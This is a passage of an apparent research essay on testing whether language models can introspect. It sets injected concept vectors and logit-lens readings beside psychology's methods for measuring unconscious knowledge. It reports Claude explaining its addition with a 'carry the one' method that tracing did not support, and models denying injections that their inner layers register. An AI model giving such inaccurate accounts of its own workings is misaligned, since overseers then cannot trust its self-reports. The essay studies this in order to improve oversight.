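Claude Opus 4.1's report of shouting, after Lindsey injected the vector for capital letters, is a possible example. Writers often use capitals to show shouting, so the vector may represent loudness at least as much as letter shape. Researchers could test this by making one vector from quiet text in capitals, such as the small print of a warranty, and another from shouted dialogue in lower case. If the original vector had effects on the model's behaviour closer to those of the second, "shouting" would be a more accurate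 name for it than "capital letters".

Without a test of this kind, researchers could excuse any wrong answer as a correlated hypothesis. When Qwen said "apple" for hundreds of unrelated concepts, its answers did not appear to track anything about the injection. Dulany and colleagues showed that people's marks predicted the scores. Researchers could test models similarly by checking whether the reported concept predicts the injected vector's effects on other tasks better than a randomly chosen concept does.

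A researcher can also be wrong about a state that seems easy to define. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a Llama model represents "carry the one" when it adds. The researchers copied the model's state from one sum into its processing of another, choosing sums so that this should introduce or remove a carry. At first, the results suggested that the middle layers held a carry variable at the last token. But the method failed completely with random sums whose outputs did not depend on the carry. The state they found may have held something else that occurred alongside the carry in their chosen examples. If they had used it to check the model's self-reports, they could have judged true reports to be false.

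### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a transcoder with 30 million features and followed the ones that led to the answer. Two sets of features worked in parallel:

- One set estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 led to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which led to one for a sum near 92.
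- The other set found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which led to one for a sum ending in 5.

Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before, not the method Claude described.

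Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model imitates the explanations people write but has to develop its own method of adding.

The information criterion raises a further question, which is whether Claude represented what the researchers asked about. "How did you get that?" is a question about a procedure, but the features they found represent intermediate results:

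| Possible question | A correct answer | Did the researchers find a feature for it? |
|---|---|---|
| What digit does the sum end in? | 5 | Yes |
| Roughly how large did the sum seem? | About 92 | Yes |
| How did you reach the answer? | By combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit | No |

The procedure is the way some features activate others, and Claude can carry it out without its activations representing that there are two paths. Similarly, someone can sort strings by familiar pairs without thinking about how they are sorting. Claude's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about whether it could report the estimate or the last digit, which it did represent.

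The criterion does not make Claude's explanation correct. Most people in Reber's experiment could say little about rules, while Claude gave a specific explanation that the trace did not support. A model that did carry the one would probably have written the same sentence, so the explanation seems to fail Lindsey's requirement that a report depend on the state it describes. The example is good evidence that a model can give a textbook explanation that is not based on the method it used.

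It is harder to rule out that Claude carried in some sense. Research suggests that some other models represent carries. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), researchers trained probes to detect carries at the units, tens and hundreds places in three-digit sums. Probes in *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggest that Qwen3-4B computes the sum of two digits and the carry at about the same depth. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports evidence that separate mechanisms handle the carry and the individual digits.

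But a probe could detect a carry in Claude even if Claude had no separate carrying step like the one people use. The digits 6 and 9 already determine that there will be a carry, and an estimate near 92 already includes its effect, since the tens add up to only 80. Claude's statement would then match something in its state without describing how it reached the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method could also have missed a step. Their transcoder only approximates Claude, and they say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They do have evidence that the addition features affect Claude's answers. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also becomes active when Claude predicts the year of a journal citation from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995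 to 1998. This example also shows why a feature's name can mislead, since a reader of the citation might not think of the task as addition.

In a fairer test of self-report, researchers could use the same kind of change to shift Claude's rough estimate from near 92 to near 72, then ask for its first impression of the sum's size before it gives an exact answer. A reply of "about 90" would not show whether Claude could report its original estimate, because it might have ignored the altered state and made a new estimate from the numbers in the prompt. But if the reply followed the altered estimate, Claude would be reporting a part of its method that its explanation had left out.

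## Whether the question was sensitive enough

People can answer "no" even when a researcher asks about exactly the knowledge they have. In Reed and Johnson's sequence experiment, people failed to recognise the runs of locations that had made them faster, which looked like good evidence of learning without awareness. Shanks and Johnstone (1999) repeated the experiment but paid people for each correct decision, and recognition was very high. Perruchet suspects that Reed and Johnson's participants found the test tedious and did not try hard enough.

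If so, the original test failed the sensitivity criterion, which requires an awareness test to be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. A model's "no" to a question about its internal state raises the same doubt, because a different prompt might have produced a "yes".

### Why free report misses so much

Shanks and St. John assume that a single store of conscious knowledge supports both what people do and what they say. If people perform well but report little, the questions may have drawn out less of that knowledge than the task did. To rule this out, a researcher must show either that the awareness test picks up all of that knowledge or that it is at least as sensitive as the task. The second is easier to arrange, and for this the two tests should take place in nearly the same setting and differ only in their instructions.

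Free verbal report differs from most tasks in many ways. In the experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, the screen, the keys and the previous response could remind people of the sequence. When the researchers later asked them to describe the rules, these reminders were gone. People may also mention only what they feel sure of, leave out what seems trivial, or assume that the researcher wants rules rather than fragments. Some of what they knew during the task may have faded before the researcher asks.

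Nelson (1978) directly compared the sensitivity of two memory tests, free recall and recognition. People learned a list of items and took one test, then took the other on the items they had missed. They recognized some items they had failed to recall, but recalled none they had failed to recognize. Free recall can therefore miss things a person knows.

### Recognition, prediction and generation

Psychologists who study sequence learning have three common alternatives to free report:

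| Test | What the person does | Evidence of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Judges whether short sequences appeared in training | Old sequences get higher ratings than new ones |
| Prediction | Chooses where the next signal will appear, without time pressure | More correct choices than people who had no training |
| Generation | Presses keys to produce a series like the one in training | More runs from the training sequence than chance would produce |

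These tests often reveal knowledge that an interview misses. In the replication of Willingham and colleagues' ten-step experiment, some people said afterwards that they knew nothing about the sequence, but then correctly predicted an average of 5.7 of the first ten locations. People who had never done the task averaged 2.7.

Perruchet and Amorim (1992) tested recognition by showing people runs of four locations and asking which had been part of the training sequence. Recognition scores correlated with reaction times at 0.82, so people tended to recognise the parts of the sequence they had learned to respond to quickly. However, Perruchet and Amorim did not separately examine people who seemed unaware, and an average across everyone could hide a few who had learned without being able to recognise anything.

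Willingham, Greeley and Bardone (1993) did look at individuals. Half of their participants responded to a repeating sequence of 16 locations and half to a random series. Everyone then answered five questions and rated five 16-step sequences, including the real one. The awareness scores correlated only weakly and unreliably with how much people had sped up, which seemed to favour unconscious learning. But of the 45 people who had seen the repeating sequence, 43 scored above the random group's median on at least one awareness measure.

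This left two people who seemed unaware. They had sped up more than the random group, but they had also started unusually slowly. Shanks and St. John add that in a group of 45, an unreliable test could misclassify two people by chance. However, about half of the people who saw random locations also beat the median on any one measure, by definition, and more than half would beat it on at least one of several. Some of the 43 people who seemed aware may therefore have known nothing either.

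People still appeared unaware when Stadler (1989) repeated Lewicki and colleagues' task with four participants and a more sensitive test. Instead of showing the final target, Stadler put a question mark in each quadrant and asked them to guess where the target would appear. They could use any knowledge they had, including fragments. They were right on 13, 11, 11 and 11 of 48 sequences, where chance would give 12, although their reaction times had improved during training.

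Shanks and St. John object that without feedback, people may have forgotten the sequences during the 48 test trials. Stadler could not give feedback without teaching people the answers. Results from the first few trials would help settle this, but Stadler did not publish them separately. The study had only four participants, so it shows at most that a dissociation can still appear on a better test.

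### When a sensitive test picks up too much

More sensitive tests have a cost, which the psychologists Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle described in 1988. To treat an awareness test as a pure measure of conscious knowledge, a researcher has to make two assumptions:

- **Exhaustiveness:** the test detects all of the relevant conscious knowledge.
- **Exclusiveness:** the test detects only conscious knowledge.

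Recognition tests probably violate exclusiveness. Practice can make a run of locations easier to perceive, and people may take that ease as a sign that they have seen it before. They would then correctly call the run old without remembering it. Perruchet concludes that recognition above chance is not compelling evidence of explicit knowledge. Generation tests have a similar problem, because people can reproduce parts of a sequence while believing they are guessing.

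The two assumptions pull against each other, which is the difficulty that Dienes and Perner raised about closely matched tests.

Reingold and Merikle proposed a comparison that needs neither assumption. A researcher gives people a direct test, whose instructions mention the knowledge in question, and an indirect test that is identical except that its instructions don't mention it. The comparison assumes only that the direct test is at least as sensitive to conscious knowledge as the indirect one. If people show more knowledge on the indirect test, conscious knowledge alone can't explain the difference. The method is hard to apply to sequence learning, where the indirect measure is a reaction time and the direct one is a rating or a choice.

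### Asking people to avoid what they know

In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced another method, process dissociation, which measures control by giving people opposite instructions. If people know something consciously, they should be able to use it or avoid using it, as instructed. An unconscious influence should push them towards the same response either way.

Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, tested people with words that appeared only briefly. For example, a person sees the word "table" flash on a screen, followed by the stem "tab". Under inclusion instructions, they complete the stem with the flashed word or, if they can't, with the first word that comes to mind. Under exclusion instructions, they must complete it with some other word.

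Let *C* be the probability that a person consciously perceives the word and can act on it, and *A* the probability that an automatic influence would produce the word by itself. Under inclusion, people give the word if they perceived it consciously, or if they did not but the automatic influence produces it. Under exclusion, they give it only in the second case, since conscious perception would allow them to avoid it:

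*I* = *C* + *A*(1 − *C*)

*E* = *A*(1 − *C*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *C*, and rearranging the second gives *A*:

*C* = *I* − *E*

*A* = *E* / (1 − *C*)

If people give the flashed word 60% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, then *C* = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and *A* = 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. A researcher who treated every correct completion as conscious would put conscious perception at 60%, twice the estimate. Debner and Jacoby argue that standard techniques substantially overestimate conscious perception. The automatic estimate, *A*, must also be compared with a baseline, because some people would complete "tab" as "table" without having seen the word.

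The equations assume that *C* and *A* are independent, so that a word which people are likely to perceive consciously is no more likely than others to come to mind automatically. According to Jacoby, Toth and Begg (1997), in *In defense of functional independence*, Curran and Hintzman (1995) objected that the two may rise and fall together across items. An invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard words shows why this matters:

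| Words | True *C* | True *A* | Inclusion | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Hard | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

Applied to the averages, the equations give the correct value for *C*, 0.40, but they give 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30 for *A*, whose true average is 0.50. Now suppose the researcher shortens the flash so that nobody perceives any word consciously, while the automatic influence stays the same. Inclusion and exclusion would both be 0.50, and the estimate of *A* would rise to 0.50. The researcher could wrongly conclude that a shorter flash strengthens unconscious perception. Jacoby and colleagues defend the independence assumption, but the example shows how much the estimate of *A* depends on it.

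Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2001) compared inclusion and exclusion directly, without the equations. They trained 24 students on a repeating sequence of 12 locations. For half of them, the next signal appeared 250 milliseconds after each response, and for the other half it appeared immediately, which left less time to form conscious expectations. The students then generated 96 key presses that resembled the sequence and another 96 that avoided it.

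The students who had trained without a pause produced about as much of the sequence when trying to avoid it as when trying to reproduce it. When trying to avoid it, they generated an average of 37.7 three-step runs from the training sequence, compared with 31.6 from a sequence they had not practised. Those who had trained with a pause managed to avoid the training sequence. The first group therefore seemed unable to control their knowledge of it.

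Wilkinson and Shanks (2004) could not reproduce this. Their participants generated more of the training sequence under inclusion than under exclusion, where they tried to avoid it and produced no more of it than baseline. Fu, Fu and Dienes (2007), in *Implicit sequence learning and conscious awareness*, noticed that Wilkinson and Shanks had rewarded people for doing well, while Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had not. They trained 56 students without a pause and offered half of them a bonus before the generation tests. Only the students without the offer produced the training sequence above baseline when trying to avoid it.

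Fu and colleagues conclude that motivation affects whether unconscious knowledge shows in behavior. A simpler reading is that people without a bonus had control over their knowledge but made little use of it, just as unpaid participants may not have tried hard at recognition. Both groups also produced more of the sequence under inclusion, which suggests they had some control. Two further experiments are harder to explain this way. Even with a reward, people could not fully avoid the sequence when the training signals had followed it only 75% of the time, or when training had been short. These experiments are better evidence of knowledge that people could not control.

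Gurnee and colleagues gave a language model a similar pair of instructions, to name the country a passage implied or to name a different one. In Jacoby's terms, removing the lens vector for "France" raised exclusion errors but hardly changed inclusion, so the estimate of control fell. Using both instructions with injected concepts would show whether a model that fails to report a concept can at least keep it out of its answer.

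### Injections that a model denied

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model can deny an injection while its intermediate layers distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. They injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then removed the vector before asking about an injected thought. The text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from stored information about the earlier tokens, which the attention blocks can use later.

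The researchers started the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes", rather than collecting thousands of answers. With a plain, correct description of the procedure, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so sampled answers would almost always be "no".

The logit lens gave a very different result. On injection trials, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest that later training may have discouraged unusual claims about the self, that such claims are rare in the original training text, or that the model falls back on "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test these explanations.

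The same question became far more sensitive when the prompt included a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier activations and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" on injection trials rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. With this wording of the question, meaningless filler text and documents of similar length about gardening or the history of introspection in psychology helped much less.

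It is tempting to conclude that the model needed accurate information about itself, but other results count against this. The table shows accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection, so guessing would give 50%:

| Model and wording | No document | Document on introspection | Meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, correct description of the injection | 50% | 70% | At most 57% |
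| Qwen-32B, false claim that researchers had retrained the model | Not above 64% | 84% | At most 61% |
| Qwen-32B, vague question about whether a concept seemed salient | 68% | 72–84% | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, correct description of the injection | 75% | 38% | Not compared here |

A false description of the procedure worked at least as well as a true one, and meaningless text was the most helpful addition to the vague question. The document on introspection made Llama say "yes" on 97% of the trials that had no injection. A prompt that makes one model more sensitive can make another model's answers useless, so researchers have to check for false alarms with each model and wording.

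Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also checked whether an injection made "yes" more likely regardless of the question. Across 16 combinations of wording and document, concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" to the question about injections by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random vectors of the same length. The probability hardly changed for factual questions with clear answers. But it shifted by up to 25.8 points for questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and in several conditions it shifted more for these than for the question about injections. Some of the extra "yes" answers may therefore reflect uncertainty.

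A further test shows that the intermediate layers held information about which concept the researchers had injected. The model saw a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, in an order that changed between trials, and had to answer with a number. Because the correct number kept changing, a simple tendency to say "love" could not produce the right answer. The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's preference among the numbers at layer 62 and calculated:

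information = *H*(choice) − *H*(choice | injected concept)

*H* is uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The result is zero if the choice has nothing to do with the injected concept, and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if the two always match. It was 0.61 bits with the plain description and 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. With the document, the concepts differed greatly:

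| Concept | Probability when injected | Average probability over all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The high figure for "programming" partly reflects a bias, since the model also favoured it when the researchers had injected something else. "Love" has a lower score, but injecting it made the model about eight times as likely as usual to favour it. Injecting "bread" made no difference, although the word is as familiar as the others.

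The researchers left out the "no injection" option when they calculated these figures, so the figures measure which concept the model favoured, not whether it would have reported an injection. Even the highest figure in the study, 1.66 bits, came from a poetic wording under which the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

### Making a model's answers more sensitive

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an even larger improvement from a small amount of training. The researchers trained a single vector and added it to the output of one feed-forward block in Gemma3-27B on every trial, whether or not they had injected a concept. The training examples covered 400 concepts and taught the model to report an injection and name the concept, or to deny an injection when there was none.

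*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the trained vector on 100 concepts that had not appeared in training. Applied at layer 29, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms, and raised the share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept by 54.7 points. Reducing the model's trained tendency to refuse requests also raised detection, with a modest increase in false alarms.

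The trained vector was the same on every trial, so it could not carry information about whether an injection had occurred. That information must already have been in the network. The vector also helped with injections at layers after the one where the researchers added it, and it made the model's style more assertive. The researchers conclude that it mainly strengthened an existing ability. Training could still have improved how the model used the information, so the result does not show that the untrained model had already formed a report and suppressed it.

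Making a model more willing to say "yes" helps only if it says "yes" more often when there is an injection than when there isn't. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one and roughly 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. Hints can also make detection worse. When the researchers told Gemma and Qwen3-235B that an injection might feel like something "on the tip of your tongue", both models detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms than with the original wording.

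### What a "no" is worth

Suppose a researcher injects a concept on half of all trials and the model answers "no". With the plain description, Qwen-32B answers "no" on 99.7% of trials with an injection and 99.8% of trials without one, so the chance that there was an injection is still about 50%. With the document on introspection, it answers "no" on 60.1% of trials with an injection and 99.2% of trials without one, so a "no" lowers the chance to 38%. Gemma's gain of 74.7 points means it missed at most about a quarter of injections with the trained vector, so its "no" would lower the chance to about 20% or less.

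A model's "no" is almost no evidence that a state is absent unless researchers have shown that the same model, asked in the same way, says "yes" when a state of that kind is present. Success with one kind of state may not carry over to another. In an exploratory test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector taken from a version of Qwen that narrow training had made broadly misaligned. On average, this raised "yes" answers to the question about injections by only 2.0 points, but raised them by 16.6 points on debatable questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Even if a model reliably reports "programming", its "no" about misalignment would therefore be very weak evidence.

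Reading the intermediate layers is more sensitive than asking the model, but it may pick up information that the model does not recognise as a sign of an injection. Reingold and Merikle identified the same weakness in awareness tests. Lederman and Mahowald argue that readings of the injected concept show only that the effects of the injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

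The "yes" at layer 60 is closer to a report than the concept readings are, because it is a possible answer to the researchers' question. The model still answered "no", and the researchers found the "yes" only by choosing which layer to read and which tokens to count. The reading is good evidence that information about the injection reached the layers where the model was forming its answer, but it is a measurement of the model's internal state rather than a self-report.

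## Knowing without knowing that one knows

Someone in Reber's grammar experiment can sort a string of letters correctly and still believe that they guessed. The psychologist Zoltán Dienes and several collaborators consider knowledge unconscious when a person has it without being aware of having it. They therefore think researchers should use subjective measures, which ask people what they think they know. Objective measures score only whether a choice is right, and count a correct answer as conscious knowledge. The subjective approach can also describe a model that detects an injected concept but names the wrong one.

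### The subjective threshold

Cheesman and Merikle (1984) distinguished two thresholds in experiments with briefly flashed colour words. As the flash gets shorter, people first reach the subjective threshold, where they say they are only guessing which word appeared. With a still shorter flash, they reach the objective threshold, where their choices fall to chance. Dienes and Berry report that words below the subjective threshold still affected people's behaviour unless they were also below the objective threshold.

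Dienes and Berry argue that the subjective threshold is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "unconscious". They add that a threshold is useful only if knowledge below it behaves differently from knowledge above it.

*Measuring unconscious knowledge* (Dienes and Scott, 2005) connects this view to the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought about being in it. Some people with brain damage can respond to objects they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. Such a person's visual system may register that an object is moving up, but the person lacks the thought "I see an object moving up".

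### Two tests of what people think they know

The guessing criterion uses only the answers that a person calls guesses. If the person gets 65 of 100 such answers right where chance would give 50, they probably have knowledge that they are unaware of. Random guessing would produce a score that high in fewer than 1 in 500 such tests.

Dienes, Altmann, Kwan and Goode (1995) found this pattern with artificial grammars. People believed they were literally guessing on about a third of their answers, but even then they sorted strings well above chance. When they had to produce random numbers while sorting, their accuracy fell only for answers in which they had some confidence. This suggests that the guesses drew on a different kind of knowledge, although accuracy on the guesses was also closer to chance and so had less room to fall.

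The zero-correlation criterion compares a person's confidence in right and wrong answers:

confidence difference = average confidence when right − average confidence when wrong

If someone sorts 65% of strings correctly, and their average confidence is 70% both when they are right and when they are wrong, they have learned something about the grammar but cannot tell when they are using it.

Chan (1992) asked some people to memorise strings and others to search them for rules. Both groups later sorted new strings equally well, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.20 for those who had memorised and 0.54 for those who had looked for rules. When people who had memorised strings judged pairs of letters instead, the correlation was 0.47, so they had a better sense of what they knew about pairs than about whole strings. Later experiments did not always find such a weak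 correlation for whole strings. Dienes and Berry therefore suggest using the correlation to measure how much people know about their own knowledge, even when it is not exactly zero.

One person can have both knowledge they are aware of and knowledge they are not. In an experiment by Dienes and Scott, people were 69% confident on average when they were right and 66% when they were wrong, a small but reliable difference. Yet when they reported 50% confidence, meaning a pure guess, they were right 57% of the time. Conversely, Scott et al. (2014) found that some people's decisions were no better than chance, but their confidence still helped distinguish their right decisions from their wrong ones.

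### Knowing that a string is grammatical and knowing why

Confidence ratings show whether people know that an answer is right, but not whether they know what makes it right. Dienes and Scott distinguish judgment knowledge, which is knowledge that a particular string is grammatical, from structural knowledge of what makes it grammatical, such as a rule, a familiar pair of letters or a remembered string. Native speakers often know with certainty that a sentence is grammatical but have no idea why.

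Dienes and Scott had people choose a basis for each answer. The table shows how they interpreted each choice when the answers were right more often than chance, with average confidence from their second experiment:

| Basis | What the person claims | Judgment knowledge | Structural knowledge | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | A coin flip would have done as well | Unconscious | Unconscious | 56% |
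| Intuition | The answer is right, but they don't know why | Conscious | Unconscious | 66% |
| Rules | They used a rule they could state | Conscious | Conscious | 74% |
| Memory | They remembered all or part of a string | Conscious | Conscious | 76% |

In the first experiment, 25 people copied out strings from one of two grammars and then sorted 58 test strings twice. They attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition, and the rest to rules or memory. Accuracy was above chance for all four categories. Among people who used both kinds of explanation, answers attributed to rules or memory were right 76% of the time, compared with 65% for guesses and intuitions.

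People also repeated their mistakes more often when they used rules or memory than when they used guessing or intuition. This makes sense if they were consciously following rules, because a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer each time. However, only ten people gave enough answers of both kinds for this comparison.

In the second experiment, 80 people either memorised strings or searched for rules, and half of them also said random numbers aloud. Neither the instructions nor the random numbers significantly changed overall accuracy. Answers based on guessing or intuition were around 60% accurate in every group. Answers based on rules or memory were generally more than 70% accurate, but this fell to 60% among people who searched for rules while saying random numbers. These results support the idea that the categories describe different kinds of knowledge. They are weaker evidence that people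 could have explained their answers, because Dienes and Scott never asked them to state the rules they said they had used.

The distinction also matters for tests in which people try to avoid a sequence they have learned. An English speaker can deliberately produce an ungrammatical string of words without being able to state the rules it breaks. Similarly, someone could avoid a trained sequence because they can tell that a run of locations belongs to it, without knowing why. Success at avoiding the sequence therefore shows conscious judgment knowledge, but not necessarily conscious structural knowledge.

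### What people mean by "guess"

The main objection is that people may say "guess" when they are merely unsure. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces this objection to Eriksen (1960), who argued that such reports may reflect how much confidence a person requires before claiming to know something. If someone calls an answer a guess when they feel 60% sure of it, 65 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that they are cautious about claiming to know.

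Dienes and Scott's results give some support to this objection. They defined a guess as an answer with no basis, yet people's average confidence in their guesses was 56%. But when people chose "guess" and gave a confidence of 50%, they were still right 57% of the time. People were also no more confident in their correct guesses than in their wrong ones.

Dienes and Scott describe another experiment in which Tymann and Dienes warned people that they were underconfident. People then called fewer answers guesses, but the remaining guesses were just as accurate as before. If they had felt surer of some guesses than others, they could have raised their confidence in the better ones, and the remaining guesses would have been less accurate.

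Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) tried to avoid the problem by having people bet on their decisions. In this method, called post-decision wagering, a person wins the stake if their decision was right and loses it if it was wrong. If they think their chance of being right is *p* and they stake *s*, then:

expected gain = *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = (2*p* − 1)*s*

A high bet is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.5, so a low bet seems to show that a person has no confidence. In an artificial grammar experiment, people were right more often than chance even when they bet low.

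But many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it. If a loss feels twice as bad as a gain of the same size feels good, the value of a bet becomes:

*ps* − 2(1 − *p*)*s* = (3*p* − 2)*s*

*Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) proposed a formal model predicting that loss aversion affects wagers. For example, if losses weigh twice as much as equal gains, someone who is 60% sure would value a £1 bet at −£0.20 and a £2 bet at −£0.40, so they would choose the smaller bet despite having some confidence.

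Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, compared betting with stating confidence. Forty students bet one or two sweets on each answer, while another 30 said whether they were guessing or sure. The bettors chose the low bet 63% of the time, whereas the other group said "guess" 46% of the time. Betting was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Bettors who were more averse to risk also seemed to have less conscious knowledge, but the researchers found no such relationship in the other group.

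Dienes and Seth then removed the risk of losing. After sorting each string, a student picked one of two shuffled cards, one of which won a sweet. The student could bet on either the card or their own answer, and lost nothing if the bet failed. Students who had no preference were supposed to choose the card. The 30 students chose it 28% of the time, and when they did, their own answers were right 58% of the time, compared with the card's 50% chance of winning. This is good evidence that they had some knowledge they were unaware of, although the advantage was small.

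In studies of perception, Jimenez and colleagues report evidence that subjective and objective thresholds sometimes coincide and sometimes differ, with either one higher. The gap between them may therefore depend partly on how researchers measure awareness.

### Detecting an injection and naming the wrong thing

When a model correctly reports an injected thought but names the wrong concept, it resembles a person who has judgment knowledge without conscious structural knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model detects the injection through a content-agnostic mechanism, which registers that something unusual has happened but not what it was. Under this hypothesis, a model that names the right concept does so because the injection makes the concept's word more likely, not because the model recognised the concept.

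Lederman and Mahowald compare this with a theory by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was. Qwen's frequent wrong answer of "apple" could be a default answer made up in this way. When the researchers simply asked Qwen to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, but only 2.1% when they asked for the first word that came to mind.

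Giving the models the concept's name beforehand helped them identify the injected concept more than it helped them detect the injection, which fits this hypothesis. When the name appeared unexpectedly in the conversation without an injection, Qwen and Llama never claimed to detect a thought.

Some of the "yes" answers may still be errors. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. The researchers therefore looked more closely at layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, an injection led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It also said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent answers to an absurd question about a politician injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected injected thoughts more often than it made either error at those layers, so a general tendency to say "yes"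 does not explain all of the detections.

Gemma detected some concepts far more often than others, so the choice of concept affects whether a model detects an injection. This is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's hypothesis if some concepts disturb the model's processing more than others. "Content-agnostic" would then mean that the mechanism does not convey which concept caused the disturbance.

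This also limits the comparison with human intuition. A person who judges a string by intuition uses structural knowledge, even if they cannot say what it is. If the hypothesis is right, the model's "yes" does not depend on recognising "bread". Asking for the concept would then mean asking about information that the judgment did not use, which the information criterion is meant to prevent.

Unlike a person who knows they are relying on intuition, the model often gives a specific wrong answer instead of saying that it does not know. Asking what the thought is about encourages this. Researchers could instead let the model choose between "I can name it" and "I can tell something is there, but not what". If it chose the first option mainly when its answer was correct, that would be evidence that it could tell when it had identified the concept.

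### Deciding whether to report a change

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) examines how a model decides to report an injection before it writes its answer. In the ten-position task, the researchers scored only the model's preference for the first token of the answer, which could be a position or "none". The model therefore could not detect an injection by reading its own earlier words.

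The researchers identified two groups of attention heads. Gate heads influence whether the model reports a position, and router heads influence which one. The gate heads are separate from the gate features found in Gemma, which push the model towards "no".

To test these roles, the researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from one run of the model into another. They selected 32 gate heads in each model, about 3–4% of all its heads, and only one or two router heads. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even if the router heads still had outputs from a run with an injection.

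They also combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. On average, the models named the position from the router heads' injection in 38–40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' injection in 3–5%. The decision to report a change also began to show in earlier layers than the position did, so a model can begin to determine whether to report a change before it determines where the change was.

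In these experiments, a model could answer "none" while its router heads carried information about the correct position. This is like a person saying they are guessing when they would choose correctly. However, the researchers created this combination artificially, so the router heads may not carry such information when a model answers "none" in ordinary trials. Researchers could apply the guessing criterion directly by removing the "none" option after the model had chosen it and checking whether the model then chose the correct position more than 10% of the time.

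The results come from models with at most 12 billion parameters, each tested with one injection layer and one strength. The models also falsely named a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection.

### Choices in place of self-reports

A model can also show knowledge of its own abilities through its choices. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence in words. In the Delegate Game, a model reads a difficult question and either answers it or hands it over to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should hand over a question when the teammate is more likely to be right, as in the choice between a card and one's own answer.

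Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so could check whether they passed on the ones they had previously got wrong. The analysis adjusted for features such as a question's topic, length and difficulty for humans, since a model could use these to decide when to pass without any knowledge of its own state. Many models still tended to pass on questions they had got wrong, but the correlation was never higher than 0.3. Passing correlated more strongly with a model's uncertainty in the first test, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over the possible answers, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model.

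The models often made poor use of this information. Several passed questions with numerical answers to their teammate more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. OpenAI's models usually passed on too few questions, which Ackerman suggests may result from their training.

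In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it what it had said. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman told the same model that its earlier answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as much as they should have.

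A model could also succeed by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices less consistent. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did better than these strategies could explain on both question sets Ackerman analysed this way.

The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may not reflect what newer ones can do. The method is more relevant here than the scores, because neither game requires a model to name the state that guides its choice. But both games concern how sure a model is and what it would answer, which people can easily describe in words, so they do not show whether a model can make similar use of a state that has no verbal label.

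### When "I am guessing" is a habit

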